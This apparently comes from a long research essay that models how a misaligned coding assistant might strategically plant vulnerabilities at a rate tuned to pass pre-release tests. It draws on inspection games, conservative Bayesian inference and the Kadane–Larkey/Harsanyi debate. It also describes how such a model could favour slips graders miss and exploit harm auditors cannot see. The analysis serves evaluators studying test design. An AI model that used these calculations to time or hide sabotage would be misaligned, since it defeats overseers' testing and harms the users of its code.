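At this threshold, the operator gains equally from diverting and from obeying the rules. The inspector's payoffs do not appear in the equation, though they affect how often the operator diverts. If h is negligible and b is 9, the inspector can miss 90% of diversions without making diversion the better choice. As b approaches zero, the inspector has to catch nearly all of them, because the operator has almost nothing to lose by being caught. A coding assistant with u = 0 similarly has little to lose, since being rejected is no worse for it than being released to do honest work.

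Avenhaus and Zamir also find that if the time of detection does not matter, the inspector should add up the discrepancies over all periods and test only the total. The company's count of vulnerabilities is such a total.

In that equilibrium the operator still diverts some of the time. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, find that, under reasonable assumptions, the operator complies if the inspector announces the procedure in advance. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call such an inspector a leader, who announces a strategy and commits to it. Announcing a limit would not make the u = 0 assistant comply fully, because some deliberate slipping always gives it a higher payoff than none.

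A known, fixed threshold has a further weakness if the other side controls its whole record, because an attacker can stay just below it. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) model a defender who must tell attackers from ordinary users, and they find that in most cases the defender has to choose the threshold at random. Where detection is uncertain, the attacker copies the relative frequencies of ordinary behaviour, so all records in that range are equally incriminating. The odds that one of these records comes from an attacker equal the loss from a false alarm divided by the gain from a detection. If the loss is a tenth of the gain, the chance is 1 in 11 for each of them, whatever the defender's prior.

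The coding assistant cannot copy honest records so closely, because it controls only the rate at which it inserts vulnerabilities and cannot remember how many it has inserted. Finding 16 vulnerabilities is therefore more incriminating than finding 10. An assistant with a memory could remove much of that difference.

*Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) compares a passive detector, whose threshold is set for undistorted behaviour, with one designed for an attacker who distorts what the detector observes. If the attacker can do this without penalty, the passive detector catches no one. The other detector raises an alarm in a different region and leaves a band of messages undecided. It performs better than the passive detector but worse than a detector that faces no attacker.

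A threshold can also affect who takes the test. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) study firms that decide whether to pay for a drug trial after the regulator sets its significance level. A looser level attracts weaker products. At the usual 5%, a drug no better than existing ones passes about one time in 20, so a trial is worth running if approval would bring in more than 20 times what the trial costs. The assistant doesn't pay for its tests or choose to take them, but an outside evaluator who tests models submitted by developers could face a similar selection effect.

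### When graders miss slips

Graders also overlook some slips. To separate this from honest error, suppose again that honest models never err, and that graders notice a fraction d of deliberate slips. An assistant with slip rate p then fails each test with probability dp, and with u = 0 its expected payoff is proportional to

p(1 − dp)^N

This is largest when dp = 1/(N + 1), so the best slip rate is

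p* = 1 / (d(N + 1))

up to a maximum of 1. The pass probability is still (N/(N + 1))^N, or about 37%, until d falls below 1/(N + 1) and the assistant slips on every task. If graders miss half of all slips, the assistant doubles its slip rate and plants 20 vulnerabilities in 10,000 tasks instead of 10. The company sees the same pass rate as before and still puts the chance of misalignment after a clean record at 27%. It has in effect run 500 tests instead of 1,000.

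By contrast, a model that slips by accident does no more damage when graders miss half its slips, but it passes more often. With a fixed slip rate of 0.3%, its chance of passing 1,000 tests rises from 5% to 22%.

Missed slips can also lead a model to slip when it otherwise wouldn't. With a compliance payoff of 0.001 and perfect grading, 1,000 tests stop the assistant from slipping. If graders miss half its slips and it takes this into account, its best slip rate is 0.1%, and it passes 61% of the time.

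For subtle sabotage, graders may miss far more than half. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had a human expert sabotage some AI safety experiments, then asked auditors to identify which ones were sabotaged and how. Human auditors fully identified 17% of the sabotage, and the best AI model 32%. If the company's graders did no better with vulnerabilities, the strategic assistant would plant them in about 59 of 10,000 tasks at the human detection rate, or 31 at the AI rate, instead of 10.

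Those auditors also raised many false alarms. At one threshold they flagged 51% of audits of sabotaged work and 31% of audits of honest work. If f is the share of honest tasks that graders flag, the slip rate that fits within k standard deviations is

k√(f(1 − f)/N) / (d − f)

At these rates, a model could sabotage about 15% of 1,000 research projects and stay within two standard deviations of the honest average. The share it could sabotage undetected may be even higher, because Shenoy and colleagues found that the human auditors did not do significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged work from honest work.

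A strategic model would also choose slips that graders tend to miss. If one kind of vulnerability is half as useful to the model as another, but graders notice it a tenth as often, the model gains five times as much from it for the same risk. A company that measures d on typical vulnerabilities will therefore overestimate how many of the model's slips it would catch. In the sabotage experiment, auditors likewise identified even less when the saboteur could choose which experiments to attack.

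### Harm that graders cannot see

In the limiting case, graders never notice a certain kind of harm. Kovařík and colleagues model this by giving the AI a third action, "pretend", which best serves its goals without any risk of detection. A misaligned AI gains more from pretending than from complying, but less than from slipping openly. It never complies, because the evaluator can't distinguish pretending from complying.

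The earlier formula for the best slip rate still applies if u stands for the value of pretending. Suppose pretending is worth a hundredth of an open slip. With 10 tests, the assistant slips openly on about 8% of tasks, and the company catches it 57% of the time. With 50 tests, the company catches it only 39% of the time. With 99 or more, the assistant pretends on every task and always passes. Over 10,000 tasks, it gains as much as from 100 open slips.

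Slightly better grading would reduce that harm, but more tests of the same kind would not. If graders noticed one hidden act in 100, the assistant would gain no more by pretending than by slipping openly at the same risk. A series of 1,000 tests would then limit the assistant to the equivalent of about 10 open slips.

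## Is the rate an adversary would choose the same as the worst case?

A strategic model's best slip rate depends on its goals, which an evaluator may not know. Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as nuclear reactor shutdown systems, can handle an unknown failure rate without guessing how it arose. In a method called conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs their evidence supports, then find the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable conclusion. Although nobody chooses reactor software's failure rate to pass a test, applying the method to the company's coding assistant gives almost the same rate as a strategic model would choose. This holds in the simple setting where honest models never err, graders notice every slip and the assistant cannot recognise tests.

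### The worst prior after a clean record

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) credit the method to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues. They give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a program fails on at most one demand in 1,000, partly because its developers had to meet a strict standard. The assessor cannot tell from the standard how to spread that 90% over the lower rates or the other 10% over the higher ones. Infinitely many priors fit the assessor's statement, and the method uses the one that gives the claim the least support after testing.

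This caution can require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor knows only how much probability that prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000, the number rises to 46,861.

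The coding assistant is a simpler case. The company gives a 50% chance to "never slips" and 50% to "slips at some positive rate", and says nothing more about the rate. For each possible rate p, it can work out the probability that the assistant slips on the next task after N clean tests:

(1 − p)^N × p / [1 + (1 − p)^N]

The top line is the probability that a misaligned assistant passes the tests and then slips. The bottom line adds the pass probability of an aligned assistant, which is 1, to that of a misaligned one. The result is small if p is tiny, because slips are rare, and small if p is large, because a misaligned assistant would have failed. It peaks where

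p = [1 + (1 − p)^(N+1)] / (N + 1)

For 1,000 tests, this gives a rate of 1.28 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts all of the misaligned half on that rate. A strategic model with u = 0 would choose 1/(N + 1), or 1.00 in 1,000. The chance of a slip on the next task is almost the same at both rates, about 1 in 3,600 at the first and 1 in 3,700 at the second.

Salako and Muhammad note that such a prior, with all its weight on a few isolated points, does not represent what the assessor believes. Nobody thinks a faulty reactor program must fail at exactly one rate. The same prior looks much less artificial for a strategic model, because a model that works out its best rate would defect at that single rate.

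### Why the two rates differ slightly

The company's worst case is at a slightly higher slip rate than the one a strategic model would choose. The strategic model maximises only the numerator of the first formula, which is its probability of passing and then slipping. The company has already seen a clean record, so it divides this by the probability of getting one. A misaligned model that slips more often is less likely to pass, which lowers both the numerator and the denominator.

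When the prior probability of misalignment is low, almost all clean records come from aligned models. The denominator, which is the overall probability of a clean record, then hardly depends on p, so the worst rate is close to the rate an adversary would choose. For priors other than 50%, the second term in the formula for the worst rate, (1 − p)^(N+1), is multiplied by the prior odds of misalignment. The product is the odds of misalignment after N + 1 clean tasks. With a 50% prior those odds are 0.28, so the worst rate is 28% above the chosen one.

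The company may also ask about more than the next task. For the expected number of slips in M tasks, the worst rate stays the same, because that number is M times the chance of a slip on the next one. For the chance of at least one slip, the corollary that Salako and Muhammad prove for clean records gives the condition

(1 − p)^M = N/(N + M) × (probability that all M tasks are clean, given the clean record)

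As the prior chance of misalignment shrinks, the last factor approaches 1 and the equation reduces to (1 − p)^M = N/(N + M), the formula for the model that needs to slip only once. The table gives the worst rates for 1,000 tests and 10,000 tasks after release.

| Chance of misalignment before testing | Worst rate for the expected number of slips | Worst rate for the chance of at least one slip |
|---|---|---|
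| 90% | 0.21% | 0.042% |
| 50% | 0.128% | 0.029% |
| 10% | 0.104% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 0.100% | 0.024% |
| Rate a strategic model would choose | 0.100% (u = 0) | 0.024% (needs one slip) |

Even in the 50% row, the differences matter little. The chance of at least one slip is 40.4% at the worst rate and 40.0% at the rate the one-slip model would choose.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain this kind of discrepancy as a difference in timing. They study a decision maker who cannot settle on one prior and uses the minimax rule, choosing the action whose worst expected loss is smallest. They describe her as playing against a bookie who picks the prior, either before or after she sees the evidence. Her best decision can differ between these two games, so a plan that was best beforehand may no longer be best once she has seen the evidence.

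Conservative Bayesian inference corresponds to the second game, because the assessor looks for the worst prior after seeing the clean record. A strategic model has to choose its slip rate before the test result is known, as in the first game. If the company looks for the worst rate before testing, and counts only slips made by assistants that pass, it gets exactly the strategic model's rate, whatever the prior chance of misalignment.

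If the only choice is whether to release the assistant, the timing makes no difference, because dividing by the probability of a clean record changes the size of the expected gain but not whether it is positive. So if release after a clean record is worthwhile at every possible slip rate in one game, it is also worthwhile at every rate in the other.

### An opponent's best strategy as a prior

The near-match between the two rates has a general explanation that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) describes how Wald came to treat statistical problems as zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The statistician chooses a decision rule, and "Nature" chooses the true state of the world. Nature's strategy can be a probability distribution over states, which is mathematically the same as a prior. Its best strategy, called the least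 favourable prior, is the distribution that leaves the statistician worst off even after the best possible reply. Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax rule is also the best rule under some prior.

Savage (1972) gives a small example in *The Foundations of Statistics*. A person may take or refuse an even-money bet on some event. The loss, which Savage measures as the shortfall from what the person could have earned by knowing the answer, is 0 for the right choice and 1 for the wrong one. Tossing a coin to decide guarantees an expected loss of one half. The least favourable prior gives the event a 50% chance, because no way of deciding then has an expected loss below one half. Under any other prior, the person could do better by taking the bet if the event is more likely than not and refusing it otherwise.

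The coding assistant can be put in the same form. Suppose the company gains 1 from each task done properly and loses 1,000 from each vulnerability. The assistant has an even chance of being aligned. If it is misaligned, it is the company's exact opponent, gaining 1,000 from a slip and losing 1 from honest work, so its compliance payoff is u = −0.001. Against 1,000 tests, its best slip rate is about 0.2%, and it passes 14% of the time.

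If a misaligned assistant slips at 0.2% and the company releases an assistant only after a clean record, the company's average gain is 0.43 for each task planned after release, counting rejected assistants as zero. No other slip rate would lower that gain under this release rule, and no other release rule would raise it at this slip rate. Each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's, so the adversary's chosen rate and the company's least favourable prior are the same.

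The conservative figure of 1.28 in 1,000 is also the rate that an exact opponent of a different company would choose. That company loses as much from one vulnerability as it gains from about 3,600 good tasks, and its exact opponent is a model with u = −0.00028. After 1,000 clean tests, the company would be undecided about releasing the assistant if it assumed the worst about the slip rate.

### When the model is not an exact opponent

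A misaligned model may have goals that are unrelated to the company's rather than opposed to them, and harm the company only as a side effect. If the company still values good tasks at 1 and vulnerabilities at −1,000, a model that cares only about slips (u = 0) would choose a rate of 0.1%, half the rate an exact opponent would choose. At that rate, the good and harm it does after release cancel out, and the company gains an average of 0.50 per planned task, compared with 0.43 against the exact opponent. A model that needs to slip only once would choose 0.024%, which gives the company an average of 0.80.

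The last figure is misleading if a single backdoor would be a disaster, because the company's loss is then no longer proportional to the number of slips. For a company that cares only whether any slip occurs, the one-slip model would be close to the worst case. How closely the chosen rate matches the worst rate depends on how closely the model's goal matches what the company fears.

Even when an adversary would choose a different rate, the worst case is useful because it is an upper bound for any goal. After 1,000 clean tests, with a 50% prior, the expected number of vulnerabilities in 10,000 tasks is at most 2.8 at any slip rate. A model with u = 0 comes closest, at 2.7. The figure is 2.2 for a model that needs at least 20 slips, 1.4 for one that slightly dislikes honest work (u = −0.002), and 1.1 for one that needs a single slip.

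A derived prior offers no such protection against a wrong guess about the model's goal. An evaluator who assumed that the assistant needed only one slip would expect 1.1 vulnerabilities, but the true figure would be 2.7 if the assistant valued every slip equally. However, an evaluator who always assumes the worst will reject some models worth releasing.

The limit also holds only for behaviour that the evaluator's priors allow. All the priors here assume a fixed slip rate and independent tasks. Salako and Zhao drop the independence assumption and let failures cluster, as they do when software meets a run of awkward inputs. They warn that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In their model, a program that fails on 1% of tasks, with a 90% chance that each failure is followed by another, would pass all 1,000 tests about 36% of the time, compared with 0.004% if failures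 were independent. An assistant that can remember earlier tasks or recognise real use can also behave in ways that no single slip rate describes, so the limit of 2.8 would not apply to it.

### Cautious about which claim?

The worst prior also depends on what the company wants to know. The table covers four questions it might ask after 1,000 clean tests, again with a 50% prior. Each row puts the misaligned half of the prior on a different slip rate and gives the highest answer to one of the questions.

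| Slip rate if misaligned | Chance it is misaligned | Chance of any slip in 10,000 tasks | Slips expected in 10,000 tasks | Chance the slip rate is above 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above zero | **50%** | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.029% | 43% | **40%** | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.128% | 22% | 22% | **2.8** | 0 |
| Just above 0.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 1.4 | **4.7%** |

For judging whether the assistant is aligned, the worst case is a defection rate too low for the tests to reveal, which leaves the chance of misalignment at 50%. But a prior that assumes such a low rate also implies that the assistant will do almost no damage. A company that adopted this prior as the "most cautious" one and then used it to estimate damage would get the lowest estimate in the table.

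*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, warns against this mistake. It finds that no prior is the worst case for every claim, and that any error from using one claim's worst prior to assess another will be towards unjustified optimism. The last column of the table corresponds to a claim that assessors often make, that a failure rate is below a required limit. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work out the least confidence an assessor can have in that claim. The worst case for it is a program whose failure rate is just above the limit.

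A single adversary cannot fill all four of these roles. If its rate is low enough to leave the company 50% confident that the model is aligned, it can do hardly any damage, and if its rate maximizes average damage, the tests will catch it more than half the time. So a company that assumes the worst answer to every question is guarding against several different models, although it will release only one.

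An evaluator who believes a derived prior can use it unchanged for all four questions, because it is a statement about which slip rate the model has. The weakness of this prior is that all four answers depend on the same assumption about the model's goal.

### Savage's objection

Wald acknowledged that we "can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the statistician's risk (quoted in Giocoli), but he thought it was not unreasonable for an experimenter who did not know Nature's choice to act as if Nature wished to. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had tried to build on Wald's work, criticised this approach in 1951 as too pessimistic, and by 1961 he was calling the minimax theory of statistics an acknowledged failure.

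Savage's best-known illustration concerns a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Someone who minimises the greatest possible loss will throw the ladder away however well it does in tests. Savage considered this absurd and the rule behind it "utterly untenable for statistics". That rule was Wald's version of minimax, which ranks choices by their worst outcomes. Savage was less critical of the version that ranks them by their greatest shortfall from the best available choice, but regarded even that as no more than a rule of thumb. Savage thought minimax seemed to assume that nature is hostile only because people confused the two versions.

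A second example shows more clearly what a real opponent changes. Someone tosses a coin 100,000 times to estimate its chance of landing heads. The obvious estimate is the share of heads. The minimax estimate is slightly closer to one half, because that is where the obvious estimate is least accurate. Its average squared error is 0.64% better than the obvious estimate's if the true chance is exactly one half, but 3.5% worse if the true chance is 0.6. Savage thought most people would sensibly prefer the obvious estimate, since they would rarely have reason to think the true chance lay so close to one half. He allowed that someone with such a reason could prefer the minimax estimate.

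An opponent's choice can be a reason to expect the worst case. If the coin's owner could choose its bias and wanted the estimate to be as inaccurate as possible, one half would be a likely choice. Similarly, an evaluator who believes that a model set its own slip rate has reason to expect a rate near the one that best serves the model. The worst case, which is a precaution for reactor software, can therefore be close to a forecast for a strategic model. How close depends on how directly the model's aims oppose the evaluator's, because the usual argument for minimax play assumes two intelligent players whose interests are exactly opposed.

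The objection still applies fully to other parts of the company's prior. Whether the assistant is misaligned depends on how developers trained it, and the assistant did not choose this in order to do well in the tests. If the company assumed the worst about this too, it would start out certain that the assistant was misaligned, and no clean record could change its mind. Like the owner of the ladder, it would throw away every assistant it built. Accidental slippers don't choose their slip rates to beat the company either, so the company should estimate those rates from experience with ordinary faults where it can. A strategic model's slip rate is the only part of the prior for which assuming an opponent describes the actual problem and is not just a precaution.

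## Can a probability be derived from another agent's best policy?

An evaluator who works out a strategic model's best slip rate and then expects the model to use it infers what the model will do from what would serve it best. Statisticians and game theorists debated this inference for human players in *Management Science* in 1982 and 1983.

### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treat a probability as a person's own degree of belief, so they hold that a player in a game should assign their own probabilities to the opponent's possible moves and choose whatever does best on average given those probabilities. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, explains that on this view no rule of Bayesian rationality determines what those probabilities should be. Whether the opponent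 is rational and what the opponent wants are empirical questions. Two rational players can follow this advice and still reach a result that is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one of them could have done better against what the other did.

A player's beliefs therefore need not follow game-theoretic solutions. *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017) reports that Kadane and Larkey wanted economists to ask where prior beliefs come from, and suggested looking to cognitive psychology for theories of how people decide. Spohn's *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* similarly treats other people's behaviour as part of the outer world, though a complicated one.

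The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes another of Kadane and Larkey's points. In a game played once, only a player's opinion about the opponent's behaviour matters in the end, and the player can average out all their other opinions. For a slip rate, this gives

P(slip rate) = sum over possible goals of P(goal) × P(slip rate given that goal)

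The game theorist John Harsanyi objected to the whole approach in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He argued that a player who rejects solution concepts discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He wanted game theory to show how to choose subjective probabilities rationally, and thought it could help players form reasonable expectations even about opponents who were not completely rational.

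The coding assistant example shows how much this information can matter. A company that knew a misaligned assistant would be strategic, with u = 0, but still used a uniform prior would put the assistant's chance of passing 1,000 tests at 0.1% instead of 37%. Kadane and Larkey's advice lets the company use everything it knows, so the company can avoid this error. But their advice gives no grounds for calling it an error, and on this point Harsanyi's complaint seems right.

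Kadane and Larkey replied in the same issue, and Harsanyi wrote a rejoinder. A year later, Kadane and Larkey's *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* argued that researchers often confuse claims about how players should act with claims about how they do act. Roth and Schoumaker's *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1983) reviewed the dispute and added some empirical results.

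The formula 1/(N + 1) gives the slip rate that a model with u = 0 ought to choose. To derive a prior from that rate, the company must also believe that the model will do what serves its goals. If it is only partly convinced, it can give the formula partial weight. Suppose it thinks that one misaligned assistant in ten would choose the best rate for u = 0, while the slip rates of the other nine follow a uniform prior. The pass probability is then 3.8%, and the chance of misalignment after a clean record falls from 50% to 3.6%. Both sides could accept this calculation, but they would disagree about where the "one in ten" should come from.

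### Betting on an opponent's move

A more technical difficulty is how to define such a probability. The usual definition relies on bets. Someone's probability for rain is 30% if they would value a dollar paid in the event of rain exactly as much as a 30% chance of a dollar. This works because betting on rain doesn't affect the weather. Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, point out that a bet on an opponent's move gives the player a new option, and the opponent may act differently because of it.

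They illustrate this with two players who each choose between two options. If both choose the first, each gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 7, and if their choices differ, neither gets anything. We would expect both to choose the second option. Each player then gets a side bet that pays 8 if the other chooses the first option. Neither bet changes a player's best reply to any given move. But each player now gets 9 if both choose the first option and 7 if both choose the second. If their choices differ, the one who chose the second gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Harsanyi and Selten's well-known theory for choosing between equilibria selects the second option in the original game and the first in the new one.

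A bet on the coding assistant's slip rate would run into the same trouble, because someone would have to measure the rate to settle the bet, and the measurement can change the rate. Suppose the company ran another 99,000 tests and would reject the assistant if it slipped in any of them. An assistant with u = 0 that foresaw this would plan for 100,000 tests in total and choose a rate of 0.001% instead of 0.1%. If the company instead settled the bet by checking the assistant's work after release, and withdrew the assistant at the first slip, its best rate would be 0.024%.

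Aumann and Dreze also reject hiding the bet from the opponent. An opponent who thinks there might be a bet is already playing a different game, and one who is certain there is none is mistaken.

Aumann and Dreze solve this by considering only options the player really has. They suppose that the player can rank lotteries whose prizes are either outcomes of the game or the chance to play it with one of the available strategies. The ranking must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and it must place one lottery above another if it gives a better result whatever the opponent does. They prove that such a player behaves as if assigning probabilities to the opponent's moves and maximising expected utility.

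The theorem shows that it makes sense to assign a probability to a strategic model's slip rate and to use that probability in decisions just as one would use a probability of rain. Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, had argued that some standard axioms of decision theory conflict with elementary principles of game theory. Aumann and Dreze conclude that the same basic logic governs decisions in games and decisions about events such as rain, provided that players rank only the strategies they have.

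But the theorem does not establish what the probabilities should be, and it does not require the opponent to play well. The player's preferences may not even determine a single set of probabilities. Suppose the company can only reject the assistant untested or release it after 1,000 clean tests, and judges a misaligned assistant solely by the number of vulnerabilities. The company might be certain that a misaligned assistant would slip on 0.3% of tasks. Or it might assign a 40% chance to a 0.1% rate and a 60% chance to a rate so high that the assistant would always fail testing. Before testing, the company would expect about 1.5 vulnerabilities under either belief, so it would make the same choice.

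### How much does rationality determine?

Harsanyi's argument assumes that players expect each other to be rational. This can lead to a regress, in which each player's best move depends on what the other expects, which depends on what the first expects. The simplest slip-rate problem avoids the regress because the company fixes the number of tests and the release rule in advance. A model that knows both can calculate its best rate without considering what the company believes about it. The derivation therefore requires the model to be rational and well informed, but not to have any view about the company's rationality.

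The regress returns if the company can't commit to its rule. The model must then predict how the company would react to a slip, which depends on what the company thinks of the model. Aumann and Dreze (2008), in *Rational Expectations in Games*, studied how much mutual rationality determines. They assumed that the players' beliefs come from a common prior and that their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each player is rational, each knows the other is, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. In a two-person zero-sum game, a player can then rationally expect only one average payoff, the value of the game. In other games, the same assumptions may allow many expectations. Harsanyi's information is therefore most useful when the model's goals are directly opposed to the company's, and a model whose goals are unrelated to the company's may be harder to predict.

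*Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (Nau 1992) takes a middle position, treating probabilities as personal but requiring the players' beliefs to fit together. A player who chooses one strategy over another should be willing to accept a small bet on the other players' moves that pays the difference between what the two strategies would earn. An outcome is jointly coherent if an observer who collects such bets from all the players cannot combine them to profit if that outcome occurs without risking a loss on any other.

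*Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games* (Nau, 2011) shows that the jointly coherent outcomes are exactly those that can occur in some correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of moves at random and privately tells each player their own move, and each player does best to follow the advice if the others do. Joint coherence usually allows a range of probabilities. In one of Nau's examples, two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which is better. Joint coherence allows certainty that both will choose the first, certainty that both will choose the second, or a coin toss between the two.

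Similarly, a company that knew the assistant's compliance payoff u exactly could narrow the slip rate to a single value. If it knew only that u was between −0.002 and 0.001, the slip rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.3%, and the chance of misalignment after 1,000 clean tests could be between 5% and 50%. Nau notes that imprecise knowledge of payoffs generally widens the range.

Joint coherence is more useful for checking beliefs than for discovering them. The bets are supposed to reveal the players' payoffs, but a deceptive model would have good reason not to offer them honestly. Nau acknowledges that secrecy and deception can affect what players reveal, but takes the amount they reveal as given.

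### Does the prior confuse belief with the test plan?

For a model with u = 0, a derived prior predicts a slip rate of 0.1% if the company plans 1,000 tests and 0.01% if it plans 10,000. This looks like a mistake, since enrolling more patients in a trial doesn't make a drug safer.

The reply is that the test plan is one of the causes of a strategic model's slip rate. Someone estimating how fast people drive on a road would sensibly lower their estimate after learning that it had more speed cameras, as long as the drivers knew about them. The plan can affect the prior only through what the model expects, so extra tests that the model did not foresee leave the prior unchanged.

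Suppose, for example, that the company convinces the assistant that it will face a million tests but runs only ten. Even if the assistant is misaligned, with u = 0 it slips about once in a million tasks, so the company should expect 0.01 vulnerabilities in 10,000 tasks. If the assistant had expected ten tests, it would have planted about 900. The safety comes from the assistant's false belief about the number of tests. Ten clean results are almost worthless as evidence of such a low slip rate, so the company needs separate grounds for thinking that the assistant holds this belief. A model that knew how much tests cost might not believe that it would face a million.

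The company will usually be unsure how many tests the assistant expected, so it should average over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks the assistant was equally likely to have expected 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tests, and it runs 1,000. A misaligned assistant has a 42% chance of passing them all, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to 30%. If the assistant is misaligned, the probability that it expected 10,000 tests also rises from 33% to 71%, because an assistant that expected more tests would have slipped less often.

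The objection therefore fails when the model knows or can guess the plan. It holds against an evaluator who puts the planned number of tests into the formula without considering whether the model could have known it, and it holds for models that slip by accident.

### What if nobody knows the model's goals?

Larrouy and Lecouteux base their account of beliefs on simulation theory, a psychological theory that people predict others by imagining themselves in their place. Such predictions go wrong if the person predicting attributes the wrong goals or beliefs to the other person, or if the other person makes decisions differently. Experiments have also found egocentric biases, in which people overestimate how similar others are to themselves. An evaluator who calculates a model's best slip rate does something similar, and could easily assume that the model has the goals of a human saboteur.

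Harsanyi's work on games with unknown payoffs suggests a remedy. The company can assign a probability to each possible value of u and work out the best strategy for each. In the first row of the table, u is certain to be zero. In the second, every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely. In the third, u is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one in a million and 1. All three rows assume 1,000 tests, a 50% prior and 10,000 tasks after release.

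| Belief about u | Misaligned assistants that pass and never slip | Misaligned assistants that pass but would slip | Chance of misalignment after a clean record | Vulnerabilities expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly zero | 0 | 37% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Evenly spread from −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.05% | 33% | 0.003 |
| Every factor of ten equally likely | 25% | 19% | 31% | 1.3 |

The chance of misalignment hardly differs between the rows, but the expected damage differs by a factor of about 800. In the second row, nearly all the misaligned assistants that pass never slip, because they value honest work enough. The rest are rare because the best slip rate is about 1/N − u when u is small, so spreading u evenly also spreads the slip rates evenly. Among assistants that slip at all, the derived prior near zero is therefore almost the same as a uniform prior.

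This objection is largely right. The derivation turns a belief about goals into a belief about slip rates, but it can't supply the first belief, so the old dispute over how to express ignorance now applies to goals. In the second row, honest work is usually worth a sizeable fraction of a slip, positive or negative. The third row allows for models that would gain thousands of times more from a slip than from an ordinary task. A company that fears a catastrophic slip has reason to prefer the third.

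The derivation still has two advantages. It lets a developer use any evidence it has about a model's goals, such as how the model was trained, that would be hard to turn directly into a belief about slip rates of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Even a developer that knows nothing about the goals can use the worst case over all fixed slip rates, which limits the expected damage here to 2.8 vulnerabilities.

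### Selection instead of choice

The model may also not optimise at all, since training adjusts its behaviour but need not produce the best policy for any goal. The usual reply is that selection can produce behaviour that looks chosen, as with weeds that came to resemble crops. Whether selection would produce the same slip rate that a strategic agent would choose depends on which behaviour is selected for.

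Suppose a developer starts with a large population of misaligned candidates whose slip rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In each round, every candidate takes N = 1,000 tests, and the developer copies those that pass all of them. After k rounds, the density of slip rates is proportional to (1 − p)^(kN).

Now suppose that slips also bring a reward when nobody notices them. This could happen if the slips are shortcuts that raise a candidate's score on other tasks, and the developer makes more copies of candidates with higher scores. If the number of copies is proportional to the slip rate, the density after k rounds is proportional to

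[p(1 − p)^N]^k

Apart from the constant M, the expression in brackets is the payoff of a strategic model with u = 0, so the density peaks at 1/(N + 1). The table shows the average slip rate after each number of rounds and the chance of passing another 1,000 tests.

| Rounds | Rate if selected for passing only | Chance of passing again | Rate if slips are also rewarded | Chance of passing again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
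| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 91% | 0.11% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.1% | 37% |

If slips are rewarded, selection soon produces almost the same result as deliberate choice. If only passing counts, the surviving candidates are harder to catch than a strategic model but do less damage. After ten rounds, a candidate that passed another 1,000 tests would plant about 0.9 vulnerabilities on average in 10,000 tasks, compared with 10 for the strategic model.

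The reply therefore works for shortcuts that earn a reward during training, but not for a backdoor that becomes useful only after release, because training would not favour a candidate for planting one. To expect a 0.1% rate of backdoors, the company needs some reason to think the model is pursuing a goal.

Selection also undermines the uniform prior, even if no candidate is strategic. If the developer has already used similar tests to choose between candidates, it has removed those that slip often, so a misaligned candidate's chance of passing is far higher than the 0.1% implied by the prior.

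The same formula can describe a model that chooses its rate badly. *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, a comment on the 1982 exchange, proposed models of competition in which behaviour depends on both rational analysis and other factors. One simple version makes the probability of choosing a rate proportional to its payoff raised to the power k. With k = 0 the model picks a rate at random, and as k grows it chooses the best rate more reliably. It passes 1,000 tests 25% of the time at k = 1, and still 7% of the time at k = 0.1. A poor optimiser can therefore pass far more often than a uniform prior predicts.

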